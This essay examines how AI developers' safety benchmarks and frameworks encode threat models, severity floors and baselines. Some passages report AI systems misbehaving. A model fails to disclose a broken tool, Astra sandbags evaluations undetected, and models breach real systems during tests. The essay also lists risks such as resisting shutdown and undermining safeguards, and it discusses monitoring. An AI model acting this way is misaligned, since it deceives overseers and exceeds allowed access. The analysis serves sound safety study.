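# How AI developers' choice of safety benchmarks reflects what they think could go wrong

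## From a feared harm to a safety score

A safety benchmark is a fixed set of tasks or questions, with a scoring rule, that measures some aspect of how safe an AI model is. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google run many safety tests before they release a large AI model, and publish results with it. The safety tests that a developer runs and reports for a model make up that model's evaluation suite.

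No suite tests for every harm, so developers choose what to test based on how they think things could go wrong. A developer who mainly fears an amateur trying to make a pathogen will want to know how well the model troubleshoots laboratory work. One who fears that the model will get around its own restrictions might block one of its commands and watch what it does next. Each developer is working from a threat model, which is a description of how a harm could come about, including who or what acts, by what steps, under what conditions and with what result. Readers usually see the score but much less often the threat model, and the score is hard to interpret without it.

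### The documents and the kinds of test

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on severe risks. In it, the developer names the risks it tracks and sets thresholds for each, which are levels of capability or risk that require stronger protections or a halt. Anthropic and OpenAI published early frameworks in late 2023, and more than a dozen companies have followed, according to *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include both companies.

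A system card, which some developers call a model card or model report, comes out with a particular model and reports its test results. The framework is a policy for models that may not exist yet.

The tests in a card measure different things. A capability test shows what a model can do when testers push it to do its best. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* (2024) calls these tests "maximal capability evaluations". Testers typically run them before the developer adds safeguards, and may use extra training, careful prompting and added tools. A related method measures uplift, which is how much more a person can achieve with the model than without it. One group of volunteers gets the model, another gets only web search, and both attempt the same tasks.

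A safeguard test shows whether protections such as refusals and filters hold when someone tries to defeat them. The usual attack is a jailbreak, a prompt written to get a model to give help its developer trained it to refuse.

A propensity test measures what a model tends to do when it is left to choose. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simple one. The testers give the model a broken search tool and a task that would normally need a web search, then count how often the model fails to disclose the problem in its final message. At the highest reasoning setting, the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol failed to disclose it ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra.

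The Forum's 2024 taxonomy has no category for propensity tests, which measure how a model tends to behave. The list was preliminary, so the gap may not mean much, but it fits the Forum's later observation that AI safety frameworks focus more on deliberate misuse than risk management in other industries does. Developers worried about misuse have reason to test what a model can do and whether its safeguards hold. They have reason to test what it does on its own only if their threat model includes harm that the AI system itself initiates.

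The results also support different conclusions. A well-run capability test showing that a model can't do something dangerous is reassuring regardless of anyone's intentions. A good safeguard result is reassuring about the attacks the testers tried and similar ones. A good propensity result holds for situations that resemble the test.

### From the list of harms to the release claim

Developers go from a feared harm to a public statement about a model in roughly six steps: a list of harms, a threat model, a threshold, a test, a score with a pass mark, and the claim made at release. The European Union's Code of Practice for AI developers follows much the same order. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, companies start from risk scenarios, model how each might unfold, use this to design tests, estimate probability and severity, and compare the estimates with criteria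 they set beforehand. OpenAI's treatment of biological risk in the Astra card is a convenient example because it includes nearly all six steps.

Only harms on the developer's list can go on to be measured. OpenAI assesses Astra against severe-harm thresholds in three categories: biological and chemical risk, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The card doesn't cover any harms that OpenAI's staff considered and set aside.

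For each harm on the list, analysts then work out how it might happen. According to the Frontier Model Forum, some start with a catastrophe and ask how a model could contribute, while others start with what models can do and ask where it might lead. For its "High" level of biological risk, OpenAI considers a novice who wants to create a known severe threat. It hypothesises that one of the main bottlenecks is laboratory skill, especially troubleshooting and the tacit knowledge that comes only from doing the work. For the "Critical" level, it considers an expert developing a new threat, or a model completing the whole engineering cycle without human intervention. The bottlenecks there include creative ideas and pathogen design. The tests for the two levels have almost nothing in common, although both levels fall under one heading on the list. OpenAI states its hypotheses in the card, but only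 in a few sentences before many pages of results, and anyone who quotes a result alone leaves them out.

A threshold turns the threat model into a rule. According to the Forum, frameworks typically apply two thresholds in sequence. The developer first asks whether the model has a capability that could enable extreme harm if the model were released without further safeguards. If it does, the developer asks whether the risk remaining after safeguards is low enough to proceed. OpenAI's High threshold depends on whether a model can give novices "meaningful assistance". Deciding what counts as "meaningful" takes considerable judgement, and the final label (High or not High) doesn't show how close the decision was.

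Then someone has to build or choose a test. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes three common approaches:

- A relative assessment compares the new model with an older one that the developer already considers safe enough.
- A bottleneck assessment checks for a particular skill that experts think stands between an attacker and serious harm.
- A threat simulation has people or models carry out a large part of the attack in a harmless form.

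OpenAI's four tests for the High level are bottleneck assessments. They are much cheaper than a simulation and easy to repeat, but they depend on experts having picked the right bottleneck, which a simulation doesn't. They also have the model answer expert-level questions on its own, although the threat model is about what an untrained person could achieve with its help. OpenAI also draws on red-teaming (structured attempts to find flaws), outside testing and earlier laboratory uplift studies, which partly makes up for this.

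OpenAI bases the pass marks for these tests on human experts' scores. On the virology questions, 36 experts averaged 22.1%, and an expert at the 78th percentile scored 30.8%. OpenAI rounds the latter figure to 31% and uses it as an estimate of the 80th percentile.

| Test | Questions | Pass mark | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% |
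| ProtocolQA (errors in published lab protocols) | 108 | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 60 | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% |
| TroubleshootingBench (errors in unpublished protocols) | 156 | 36.4% | 48.44% | 63.46% |

The last column counts refusals as successes, because Astra refuses some of the questions and a refusal doesn't show whether the model knew the answer. This gives a cautious upper bound. Astra's plain score on tacit knowledge is well below the pass mark, but its adjusted score is above it, so the adjustment raises the number of tests Astra passes from two to three out of four. We can't tell from either count how much a novice would gain, since using the 80th-percentile expert as the yardstick for that is a matter of judgement. OpenAI calls its thresholds "indicative", which seems fair.

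*Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) reports a crossed evaluation of five safety benchmarks in which the choice of scoring method changed the safety estimates more than the choice of prompts did. Rankings in the middle of the field were unstable. OpenAI warns that readers should generally not compare the card's safe-completion scores directly with those in its older cards, because its policies, graders and datasets change.

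The final result is a claim, in this case that OpenAI treats Astra as High in biological and chemical capability, as a precaution, and keeps the corresponding safeguards in place. The card shows the reasoning, which shorter public statements tend to leave out. For example, OpenAI has written that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests on OpenAI's set of cyber jailbreak evaluations, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In the card, OpenAI explains that attacker models wrote the prompts in its fixed jailbreak set with instructions to break past GPT models, so low refusal rates are to be expected for the older models. If the 59% comes from that set, which seems likely, then part of the gap comes from how OpenAI made the test. Part of it probably does reflect a safer model, since an attacker that played no role in Astra's training wrote half of the prompts.

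The safety claim a developer makes at release can also change even if no benchmark has changed. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model acting against its developers' intentions) as "low rather than very low". It attributes the change to greater uncertainty after recent incidents during cybersecurity evaluations.

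### Working back from a test to its threat model

If a developer has not published its threat model, a reader can infer much of it from the test by asking who is acting, what help they have, what they are doing, under what conditions, and what counts as failure.

HarmBench, for example, is a public set of 400 harmful requests. It is part of HELM Safety, a leaderboard that compares models from many developers. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. About half of the items are direct requests for something harmful, such as help with a cybercrime. The model answers, two other language models rate the answer on a five-point scale, and HELM Safety averages their ratings.

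In one of the direct requests, for example, a person who wants to do harm says so openly and asks the model for some text. The person has no help apart from the model, such as an accomplice or jailbreaking software, and shows no expertise. The request is a single message with no earlier conversation, and the model has no tools for acting in the world. The model fails if the judges find its answer harmful. Nobody checks whether the instructions would work, or whether the person could have found them in a library.

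The threat model is therefore a wrongdoer who asks openly for help and gives up after one refusal. Such people surely exist, and a model that helps them has a safety problem. But the test would miss someone who splits a harmful project into ten innocent-looking questions, or a model that does damage while carrying out an ordinary task.

Changing one answer can greatly change the test. In another of its jailbreak tests, OpenAI lets the attacker read each reply and adjust its strategy over several turns. The attacker gets a limited number of attempts, and the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. If the attempts were independent, a model with a 99% chance of giving no unsafe help on each attempt would pass a 100-attempt test only about 37% of the time. Both tests measure refusal, but a model could do very well on one and badly on the other. In the broken-search test,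 the answer to "who acts?" is the model itself, and there is no wrongdoer.

Many safety benchmarks represent the threat as an openly harmful request made in a single message. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 68% rely on isolated, single-turn interactions.

Even when the threat model is known, a safety score may have low construct validity, which is the degree to which a test measures the property it is said to measure. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, describe construct validity as having measures "that represent what matters to the phenomenon". *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that a benchmark can reproduce its score perfectly while leaving out much of what it is said to cover. Yu and colleagues see a particular difficulty in safety testing, which they call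 a "proxy-of-a-proxy", where a set of prompts stands in for safety and a number then stands in for the model's answers. As a result, halving a toxicity score does not necessarily halve the harm that users suffer.

Stewart and colleagues tested whether refusal scores reflect a single tendency to refuse harmful requests. They began with four datasets in HELM Safety that might plausibly measure this tendency. Three were saturated, meaning that models scored too high for the tests to tell them apart, with average pass rates between 92% and 94%. That left HarmBench, where the average pass rate was 67%. If a single tendency lay behind the scores, a statistical model with one underlying trait should predict fairly well which AI models pass which items. It did noticeably worse than a model with three traits, one each for direct requests, requests inside a longer scenario, and requests for copyrighted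 text. The prediction error on held-out answers was 0.322 for the best one-trait model and 0.258 for the three-trait model.

The result applies to the 81 models in that pool and may not hold for others. Of the 398 items in the analysis, 100 concern copyright and 56 concern chemical or biological harm. In practice, a developer could raise its HarmBench score substantially by teaching a model not to reproduce copyrighted text, and a reader who saw only the total might conclude that the model had become less useful for causing chemical or biological harm.

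### Risk as a set of scenarios

To say what a suite leaves out, one needs some idea of the whole. Risk analysts have used one since Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, proposed that a risk analysis answers three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences? Each answer is a triplet of a scenario *s*, its probability *p* and its consequence *x*. The risk is the whole set of triplets:

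R = {(s₁, p₁, x₁), (s₂, p₂, x₂), …, (s_N, p_N, x_N)}

A benchmark suite covers the scenarios its tests would detect. Any other scenario is an omission, whether the developer left it out on purpose or never thought of it, and outsiders may not be able to tell which happened. Kaplan and Garrick describe a man in Los Angeles who would have said there was no risk in reaching into his mailbox, because he didn't know that someone had put a rattlesnake in it. They conclude that risk is relative to what the observer knows.

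Kaplan and Garrick also addressed an objection to a large study of nuclear reactor safety. Critics had argued that any list of scenarios is finite, and that the worry is about the ones nobody has listed. Kaplan and Garrick accepted the point but replied that it applies equally to every alternative, including not building reactors, so it can't by itself decide between them. They suggested adding an "other" row to the list for everything not yet thought of, and estimating its probability from the evidence like that of any other row. That evidence always includes the fact that nothing in the "other" row has happened so far, since anything that had happened would have its own row.

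An invented example shows how much the list of scenarios matters. Suppose that a model's known risk consists of four scenarios, and that the developer tests for only two of them, A and B. The expected harm from each scenario is its probability times its consequence, measured in some common unit of harm.

| Scenario | Probability | Consequence | Expected harm | Tested? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01 | 1,000 | 10 | Yes |
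| B | 0.02 | 300 | 6 | Yes |
| C | 0.3 | 20 | 6 | No |
| D | 0.05 | 200 | 10 | No |

Coverage is the share of a stated list of risks that a suite tests. If we weight each risk by its expected harm, the weights total 32 and the tested risks account for 16, so coverage is one half.

Now suppose the developer counts only consequences of 100 or more. Scenario C drops off the list, the total falls to 26, and coverage rises to 16/26, about 62%. The developer has written no new tests, and C is as likely and as harmful as before. Raising this floor to 250 would also remove D and bring coverage to 100% with the same two tests. Real frameworks also have severity floors, though not always in numbers.

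The rule may still be sensible if testing time is scarce and needs to go to the worst outcomes, and the developer may have a separate team that handles frequent, smaller harms such as C. But C is by far the most likely of the four scenarios, and whether the rule sets good priorities depends on what happens to C afterwards, which the coverage figure doesn't show. Under the first rule, by contrast, D stays on the list as a visible gap that someone can ask about.

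Expected harm is a simplification. Kaplan and Garrick thought it misleading to define risk as probability times consequence, because a rare disaster and a common mishap can have the same product. In the table, A and D both come to 10, although D is five times as likely and a fifth as bad. People who care especially about the worst cases would give A more weight, so by their measure the suite would cover more than half of the risk even before anyone changes the list.

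The "other" row has the opposite effect. If it were worth 8 units, coverage of the original list would fall from 50% to 16/40, or 40%. The figure of 8 is a guess, and it is hard to improve for a new AI model. Running a type of reactor for decades without a surprise gives some evidence that surprises are rare, but a month of using a model gives very little.

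## How developers choose which risks to test

The severity floor that removed scenario C in the example above is one of several filters that developers apply before building tests. A harm that doesn't pass these filters has no threshold, so no test result for it commits the developer to a response. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind filter differently, so they end up with different lists of harms.

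The newest version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect in July 2026, and the newest version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* came out in April 2026. OpenAI has two frameworks. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets the company's own rules for the most severe risks, and its *Frontier Governance Framework*, added in May 2026, explains how the company meets its legal obligations.

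Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI began rewriting the Preparedness Framework after an unreleased model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and after tests suggested that Astra might have reached the framework's highest level of cyber capability. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described safeguards for research, internal use and public release, but the April 2025 version of the framework still appears to be current.

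### What is on each list

In the table below, "tracked" means that the framework sets a threshold for the risk. "Under study" means that the developer lists the risk but either has no threshold for it yet or calls the threshold exploratory. "Absent" means that the framework has no entry for the risk, though the company may still work on it elsewhere.

| Risk | Anthropic | OpenAI (Preparedness) | OpenAI (Governance) | Google |
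|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Tracked | Tracked | Tracked | Tracked |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Absent | Under study | Under study | Tracked |
| Cyberattack | Absent | Tracked | Tracked | Tracked |
| Manipulation of beliefs and behaviour | Absent | Absent | Under study | Under study |
| AI that speeds up AI research | Tracked | Tracked | Tracked | Tracked |
| AI that undermines human control | Tracked | Under study | Under study | Tracked |

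The four lists agree fully on only two rows, and even there the thresholds differ. For AI that speeds up AI research, Anthropic sets its threshold at double the normal rate of progress, if automation is a plausible cause. Models that could replace its whole research staff at competitive cost would also meet it. OpenAI's lower level, High, requires a model that helps every researcher as much as a capable engineer working as their assistant would. Its Critical level requires either a superhuman AI researcher or a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. If AI tripled the pace of a company's research, the company would cross Anthropic's threshold but, on speed alone, would still be well short of OpenAI's Critical level. Google gives no number and refers to progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates".

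Anthropic's threshold for misaligned systems depends on both what a model can do and how people use it. It applies to AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets and a moderate capacity to act on their own and use subterfuge. The same model might cross the threshold at a company that lets it write most of the code but not at one that uses it to answer customers' questions. Google's threshold depends on capability alone. A model reaches it when it understands its own situation and can get around basic oversight well enough that Google can't rule out the model significantly undermining human control.

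Developers that test for the same risk can also disagree about who might cause the harm. Google currently judges that background checks and access restrictions adequately address the risk of its own staff misusing a model's dangerous capabilities. Anthropic recommends that, once AI can automate research, developers should have controls that bind every employee, "up to and including the company's CEO". These positions are compatible because Anthropic's recommendation is for more capable models and for the industry as a whole. But testing whether an outsider can get past a model's safeguards would cover most of the misuse that Google worries about, while missing misuse by an executive with access to a version without safeguards.

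### OpenAI's filters

OpenAI states its filters more explicitly than the other two companies and acknowledges that Meta's framework partly inspired them. A capability becomes a Tracked Category, with thresholds and required safeguards, if it creates a risk that meets all five criteria: plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and instantaneous or irremediable. If a capability doesn't qualify but could still contribute to severe harm, OpenAI may make it a Research Category, which means staff develop the threat model and look for ways to measure it.

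A risk is plausible if someone can identify a causal pathway from the AI capability to a severe harm. This is a low bar for harms that people have thought of, since they need only a credible story and don't have to show that it is likely. But this first criterion excludes every harm that nobody has thought of. The rattlesnake would have failed it, because the man in Los Angeles could not have described a causal pathway from his mailbox to a snakebite.

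OpenAI counts a harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It set the threshold this high so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size. The threshold excludes harms that are common but individually small, as well as some that most people would call disasters, such as an attack that kills 300 people.

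Developers may still test for those harms. In the Astra system card, OpenAI reports how the model handles conversations with teenagers about self-harm, eating disorders and four other subjects, none of which is in the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI can't release a model that reaches the High level for biological weapons until its leadership is satisfied with the safeguards, but the framework has no such rule for a bad score on eating disorders.

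Anthropic's severity threshold is even higher, or at least vaguer. It uses "catastrophic risk" for the most severe potential harms, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems", and deliberately avoids any statutory definition. For new biological and chemical weapons, it uses a more concrete threshold of an event at least as bad as COVID-19.

Google has added a second, lower floor for how severe a risk must be before it is tracked. Google DeepMind (2025) described its framework as addressing risks in proportion to their severity, and in April 2026 the company added "tracked capability levels" below its critical ones. One of them covers help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks that could do "significant but not severe harm". This seems a sensible way to avoid excluding smaller harms, since they stay on the list but get lighter treatment.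 So far, though, Google has set these lower levels only for such weapons and for misalignment, and not for cyberattacks, where moderately severe harm is probably much more common.

OpenAI calls a harm "net new" if it could not have been brought about with the tools of 2021 "at that scale, by that threat actor, or for that cost". The harm need not be unprecedented, so a known nerve agent counts if an amateur could now make it. The criterion excludes only harms that AI does not make easier, cheaper or larger.

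The last criterion is that people feel the harm immediately, or that no feasible measure could stop it once it is under way. This excludes harms that build up slowly and leave time to respond, unless they are irreversible. OpenAI justifies tracking AI self-improvement partly by arguing that a rapid, hard-to-follow acceleration might be impossible to undo. The criterion is hardest to apply to slow harms that society could fix in principle but might not fix in practice. OpenAI's wording refers to "a lack of feasible measures to remediate", and it is unclear whether a measure that needs years of political agreement counts as feasible.

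Google also appears to consider how quickly harm could unfold, but uses this to decide how to respond. Its framework describes harmful manipulation scenarios as having "lower velocity" and notes that society can defend itself against large-scale misuse. Google treats these as reasons against very costly security for models capable of such manipulation, but keeps manipulation on its list of risks.

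### Compared with what?

Whether a risk counts as net new depends on the baseline, and the companies have picked different ones. OpenAI compares a model with the tools of 2021. Google counts harm beyond what would happen in a world without generative AI. For new chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic asks what a team could do with only the best AI models of 2023.

All of these baselines are fixed in the past, which matters more than the exact year. Suppose an amateur attacker succeeds in 1 out of 100 attempts with the tools of 2021, in 5 with the best model already on the market, and in 6 with a new model. Success is six times as likely with the new model as with the 2021 tools, but only a fifth more likely than with the existing model. The first comparison measures how much danger AI has added altogether, and the second measures how much of it the developer could prevent by holding back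 the new model.

Both the total danger and the amount a new model adds to it are worth knowing. But if every developer measured only the added danger, the total could climb from 1 in 100 to 60 in 100 in small steps, even though no single release made much difference.

OpenAI and Google define their thresholds against fixed baselines, but they consider competitors' models when deciding which safeguards are enough. OpenAI may relax its requirements if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It would have to rigorously confirm that this had happened, find that the change doesn't meaningfully increase overall risk, announce the change, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Google treats the existence of another company's public model with the same capability and weaker protections as one factor in its ordinary risk assessment. It doesn't require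 itself to announce the change or keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

Anthropic's policy separates what the company plans to do whatever its competitors do from what the whole industry would need to do to keep catastrophic risk low, which it says it can't commit to alone. It argues that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace. That may well be right, but each developer is judging its own competitors and has a commercial interest in the answer. It helps when a developer reports both the absolute risk from its models and the risk they add given everyone else's. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, notes with approval in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company's August 2026 Risk Report covers both.

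### When nobody knows how to measure a risk

OpenAI's remaining criterion is that a risk be measurable, meaning that the company can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for severe harm. This criterion depends on the state of testing, while the other four concern the harm itself, so a risk can fail it and still be as likely and as deadly as any on the list.

Crossing a threshold for a risk on OpenAI's list has serious consequences, up to a halt in development, so the company wants tests with high precision (few false alarms) and high recall (few misses). Without a test, staff would have to trigger those consequences on a hunch or never trigger them. A threshold that nobody can check might also do some harm by reassuring people that someone is monitoring the risk. These are good reasons not to write a threshold yet, but weaker reasons to leave a risk off the main list, because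 readers could easily take its absence to mean that OpenAI considers it minor.

OpenAI, for example, moved nuclear weapons to its Research Categories, explaining that much of the necessary expertise is classified and that nobody can fully study the subject outside a classified setting. It also points out that fissile material and specialised equipment are hard to get. If these physical barriers are high enough, the risk is low and testing can wait. But if the main problem is that OpenAI's staff can't see the classified material, then they don't know how much a model would help, and the risk might be high.

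Four other Research Categories concern what a model might do on its own:

- carrying out a long sequence of harmful actions without human direction
- surviving and copying itself while resisting shutdown
- undermining the safeguards placed on it
- "sandbagging", which is behaving differently in a test from how it would in real conditions, for example by hiding what it can do

OpenAI leaves capabilities in this group either because no one can measure them rigorously yet, or because they aren't directly harmful and matter mainly by weakening other protections.

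A model that sandbags hides its abilities during testing. The better it does this, the harder those abilities are to measure, and the weaker the case for tracking them under a rule that requires good measurement. This is no longer a remote possibility. In the Astra card, OpenAI reports that when testers instructed the model to evade its monitors, it could underperform on evaluations without being detected. When left to itself, however, Astra respected safety boundaries better than its predecessor did in OpenAI's tests.

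The risks in OpenAI's Research Categories can affect a release, but mostly when a model crosses a threshold in a Tracked Category. When a model reaches High or Critical in any Tracked Category, OpenAI requires a report on safeguards against the model itself acting harmfully. If testers find sandbagging, they are supposed to overcome it or use a cautious upper estimate of the model's ability. A model that was very good at escaping control but mediocre at biology, hacking and AI research would trigger few of the framework's requirements. Such a model seems unlikely, since escaping control probably takes some skill at hacking, and this may be why OpenAI is comfortable with the arrangement.

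Uncertainty about a risk is a reason to delay making it a Tracked Category, but once the risk is tracked, uncertainty becomes a reason for caution. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical cyber level. Because a threshold already existed, OpenAI tightened its security before it was sure Astra had reached it.

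Google's threshold for stealth is based on what the company "cannot rule out", so poor tests would make it easier to cross, rather than harder. Crossing it leads to periodic assessments of the risk, including the risk from using the model inside Google. The drawback is that a developer might have to treat nearly every advanced model as having crossed the threshold, which would make the label less meaningful. Google reduces this problem by attaching a lighter response to this threshold than to its critical ones.

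The preference for measurable things also affects how developers test for risks they already track. Anthropic has a threshold for AI that automates research in fields where rapid progress could threaten international security, such as energy, robotics, weapons development and AI. For now it tests only AI research, because it expects models to be strongest there, finds that field easier to assess, and thinks faster AI research could quickly bring on all the other threats. OpenAI tracks biological and chemical weapons together, but it prioritizes biological tests and uses them as the indicator for the whole category because biological weapons could do more damage. Testing part of a broad category this way is reasonable as long as that part gives the first warning. OpenAI's approach would work poorly for a model that was unusually good at chemistry but only average at biology.

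### Cyberattack

Of the risks they track, the companies differ most clearly on cyberattack. OpenAI and Google both have thresholds for it. Under its framework, OpenAI rates a model High if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating entire operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It rates a model Critical if, without human help, the model can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack given only a general goal. Google has one level, for models that help enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale".

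Anthropic's policy has four thresholds, and none is for cyberattack. Two are for chemical and biological weapons, one for known types and one for new types. The others are for misaligned systems and for automated research. The company's August 2026 Risk Report, a 186-page assessment of its models, seems to be organized the same way. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about what the report means for cybersecurity, counts four threat models, or three if the two kinds of chemical and biological weapon are combined. Mowshowitz calls it odd "even now" to exclude cyber risks from the core threat models. He says he understands the argument that they aren't catastrophic enough on their own, but thinks that in practice Anthropic needs to deal with them.

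That argument fits Anthropic's definition of catastrophic risk. A cyberattack that cost $300 billion would meet OpenAI's severity threshold, but it would not obviously be an existential threat or fundamentally destabilise global systems, as Anthropic's definition requires. The two companies could therefore agree about how much damage a hacker with an advanced model might do and still disagree about whether hacking belongs on the list.

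OpenAI also tracks hacking ability because a model that has it might bypass the isolated environments and monitoring that OpenAI uses to contain it, and so compromise the company's "ability to track and mitigate all other risks". On this view, hacking matters even if no single attack is catastrophic, because the other safeguards work only if the model can't break them.

Events in the summer of 2026 support this view. One was the break-in at Hugging Face, and Axios also reports that Anthropic found evidence of its own models breaching real systems during evaluations. Anthropic can reply that its threshold for misaligned systems already covers hacking by the model itself. The gap in its list is narrower than the table suggests. It concerns people who use a model to attack others and might do a great deal of damage without destabilising the world.

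Anthropic deals with people who misuse AI for cyberattacks mostly by monitoring for them. It analysed 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity, all with enough detail to study the attackers' techniques. It found that attackers were using AI in the later, more complex stages of their operations and that attacks were becoming more autonomous. As a result, the old ways of telling high-risk attackers from low-risk ones work less well. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026 and assesses uplift by how much AI adds to the speed, scale and depth of an attack.

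This kind of evidence has a big advantage over a benchmark because it comes from real attackers. It has also led Anthropic to think that the greater danger is AI helping attackers at every stage, so that they can work faster against more targets with fewer resources. The company thinks many commentators concentrate instead on AI writing large numbers of exploits (programs that take advantage of a security flaw). If Anthropic is right, a test of whether a model can find unknown flaws would miss much of the harm. OpenAI's High level at least allows for this harm, since it includes scaling up ordinary attacks.

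But threat intelligence comes after release, when it can lead to a ban and perhaps to better filters. A threshold can show beforehand that a model is too dangerous to release, and OpenAI's had visible effects. When OpenAI announced its doubts about Astra on August 7, 2026, it was already pausing internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the steps it took over the next days, including monitoring every use of Astra with tools. OpenAI estimated that its monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered. For two weeks, the company also paused one kind of training on models meant for release, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold, though it attributes these steps partly to the Hugging Face incident.

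OpenAI released Astra on September 3 with a Critical rating. Reaching that threshold forced OpenAI to spend time and money before the release and to explain itself publicly, but didn't prevent the release. Anthropic may take similar precautions with a model that is equally good at hacking, but its policy doesn't commit it to doing so at any particular level.

### The lists that come from law

Legislators also define the risks that concern them. The European Union's Code of Practice specifies four risks for developers of the most advanced models to assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It also requires them to look for others. Under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, a risk is catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion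 in property damage or losses.

The companies have responded differently. Anthropic limits its policy to the risks it considers most important and handles legal definitions in separate documents. Google has one framework, with four areas that closely match the European list. OpenAI (2026) describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach and says the Governance Framework applies the relevant parts of it to specific regulations.

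OpenAI's two frameworks list somewhat different risks. The Governance Framework includes harmful manipulation, while the Preparedness Framework has had no such category since OpenAI dropped persuasion in 2025. The Governance Framework also has a category for loss of control, which includes AI self-improvement and some of the autonomous behaviour that the Preparedness Framework leaves in its Research Categories. Its definition of loss of control borrows partly from criminal law and includes a model acting on its own in ways that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did them.

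OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets a much higher severity floor than the legal one OpenAI also uses. If "thousands" of people means at least 2,000, the framework requires about 40 times as many casualties and at least 200 times as much financial damage. A cyberattack that cost $20 billion would be far above the legal floor but far below the framework's. OpenAI acknowledges the difference and explains that the framework may use different definitions because it exists partly to advance the science of managing severe risks.

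The legal floor must also be reached in a "single incident". If criminals used a model to commit a thousand unconnected frauds of $2 million each, the frauds would total $2 billion, but none would come near the floor. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has no such wording, but its requirement that harm be immediate or irremediable would probably exclude most of these frauds.

Listing a risk in law doesn't guarantee that developers will test for it. OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of harm for three of the four European risks, but describes its approach to the fourth, manipulation, as exploratory. It defines three tiers of capability, with examples, for each of the first three risks and none for manipulation. OpenAI argues that influence campaigns and similar harms are best handled by monitoring after release, because the damage depends heavily on how people use the model. This argument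 has some merit, since a persuasive paragraph that is harmless in a test may do harm when someone posts it from 10,000 fake accounts. But the harm from a computer exploit also depends on how people use it, and OpenAI tests for exploits before release.

The duty to look for other risks has had little visible effect so far. OpenAI says it draws on internal research, outside experts and governments to identify systemic risks, but the categories it currently lists are the same four that the Code specifies. Perhaps the search was thorough and found nothing else serious enough, but outsiders can't tell because the framework doesn't name any candidates that OpenAI considered and rejected.

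*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, says that company frameworks served as a foundation for the California and European rules and for New York's RAISE Act. The legal lists are therefore not an independent check on the companies' choices. When a company's list matches the law, part of the reason may be that the law started from lists like it. This makes the agreement on biological weapons weaker evidence than it looks that everyone has examined the alternatives and reached the same conclusion. The disagreement over manipulation is more informative, because European regulators kept it on their list after OpenAI had decided that it didn't meet the company's criteria.

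## Dropping a risk, moving a threshold or replacing a test

Developers revise their lists, thresholds and tests often. OpenAI dropped persuasion in 2025, and Anthropic reworded two of its four thresholds between February and August 2026. Critics sometimes say that a change like this defines a risk away, meaning that the danger is the same as before but the developer no longer has to report it. It is easy to make this charge about any omission, so it helps to set out what would have to be true for it to stick:

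- The harm was foreseeable when the developer left it out.
- It was severe enough to count by the developer's own standard.
- Leaving it out changed what the developer could claim at release.
- Nothing else covered it.

Each condition rules out an innocent explanation. It would be unfair to blame a developer for missing something nobody could have foreseen. The harm has to be severe by the developer's own standard, because otherwise the charge is only a complaint that the company should care about something else. If the model would have received the same rating and safeguards anyway, the omission did not affect the claim. If another team handles the harm by other means, the company has only divided up the work. In the invented example with four scenarios, raising the severity floor to 250 let the developer claim full coverage with the same two tests, but the charge would still fail if someone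 else was dealing with scenario D.

The conditions don't include motive, because outsiders rarely learn why a company changed a rule, and a well-meant change can leave the same gap as a cynical one.

### Persuasion

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) lists persuasion as one of four tracked categories, along with cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats. OpenAI reasoned that strong persuasion is rare because it takes people a lot of effort, and that a model could make it almost effortless. It therefore rated models by the kind of human persuasion they could match.

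| Level | What the model can match or do | What OpenAI feared |
|---|---|---|
| Low | A low-quality article | Very little, since such articles are everywhere |
| Medium | A typical op-ed, or a conversation with an ordinary person | Help with biased journalism and typical scams |
| High | A "country-wide change agent" | Dramatic effects on elections |
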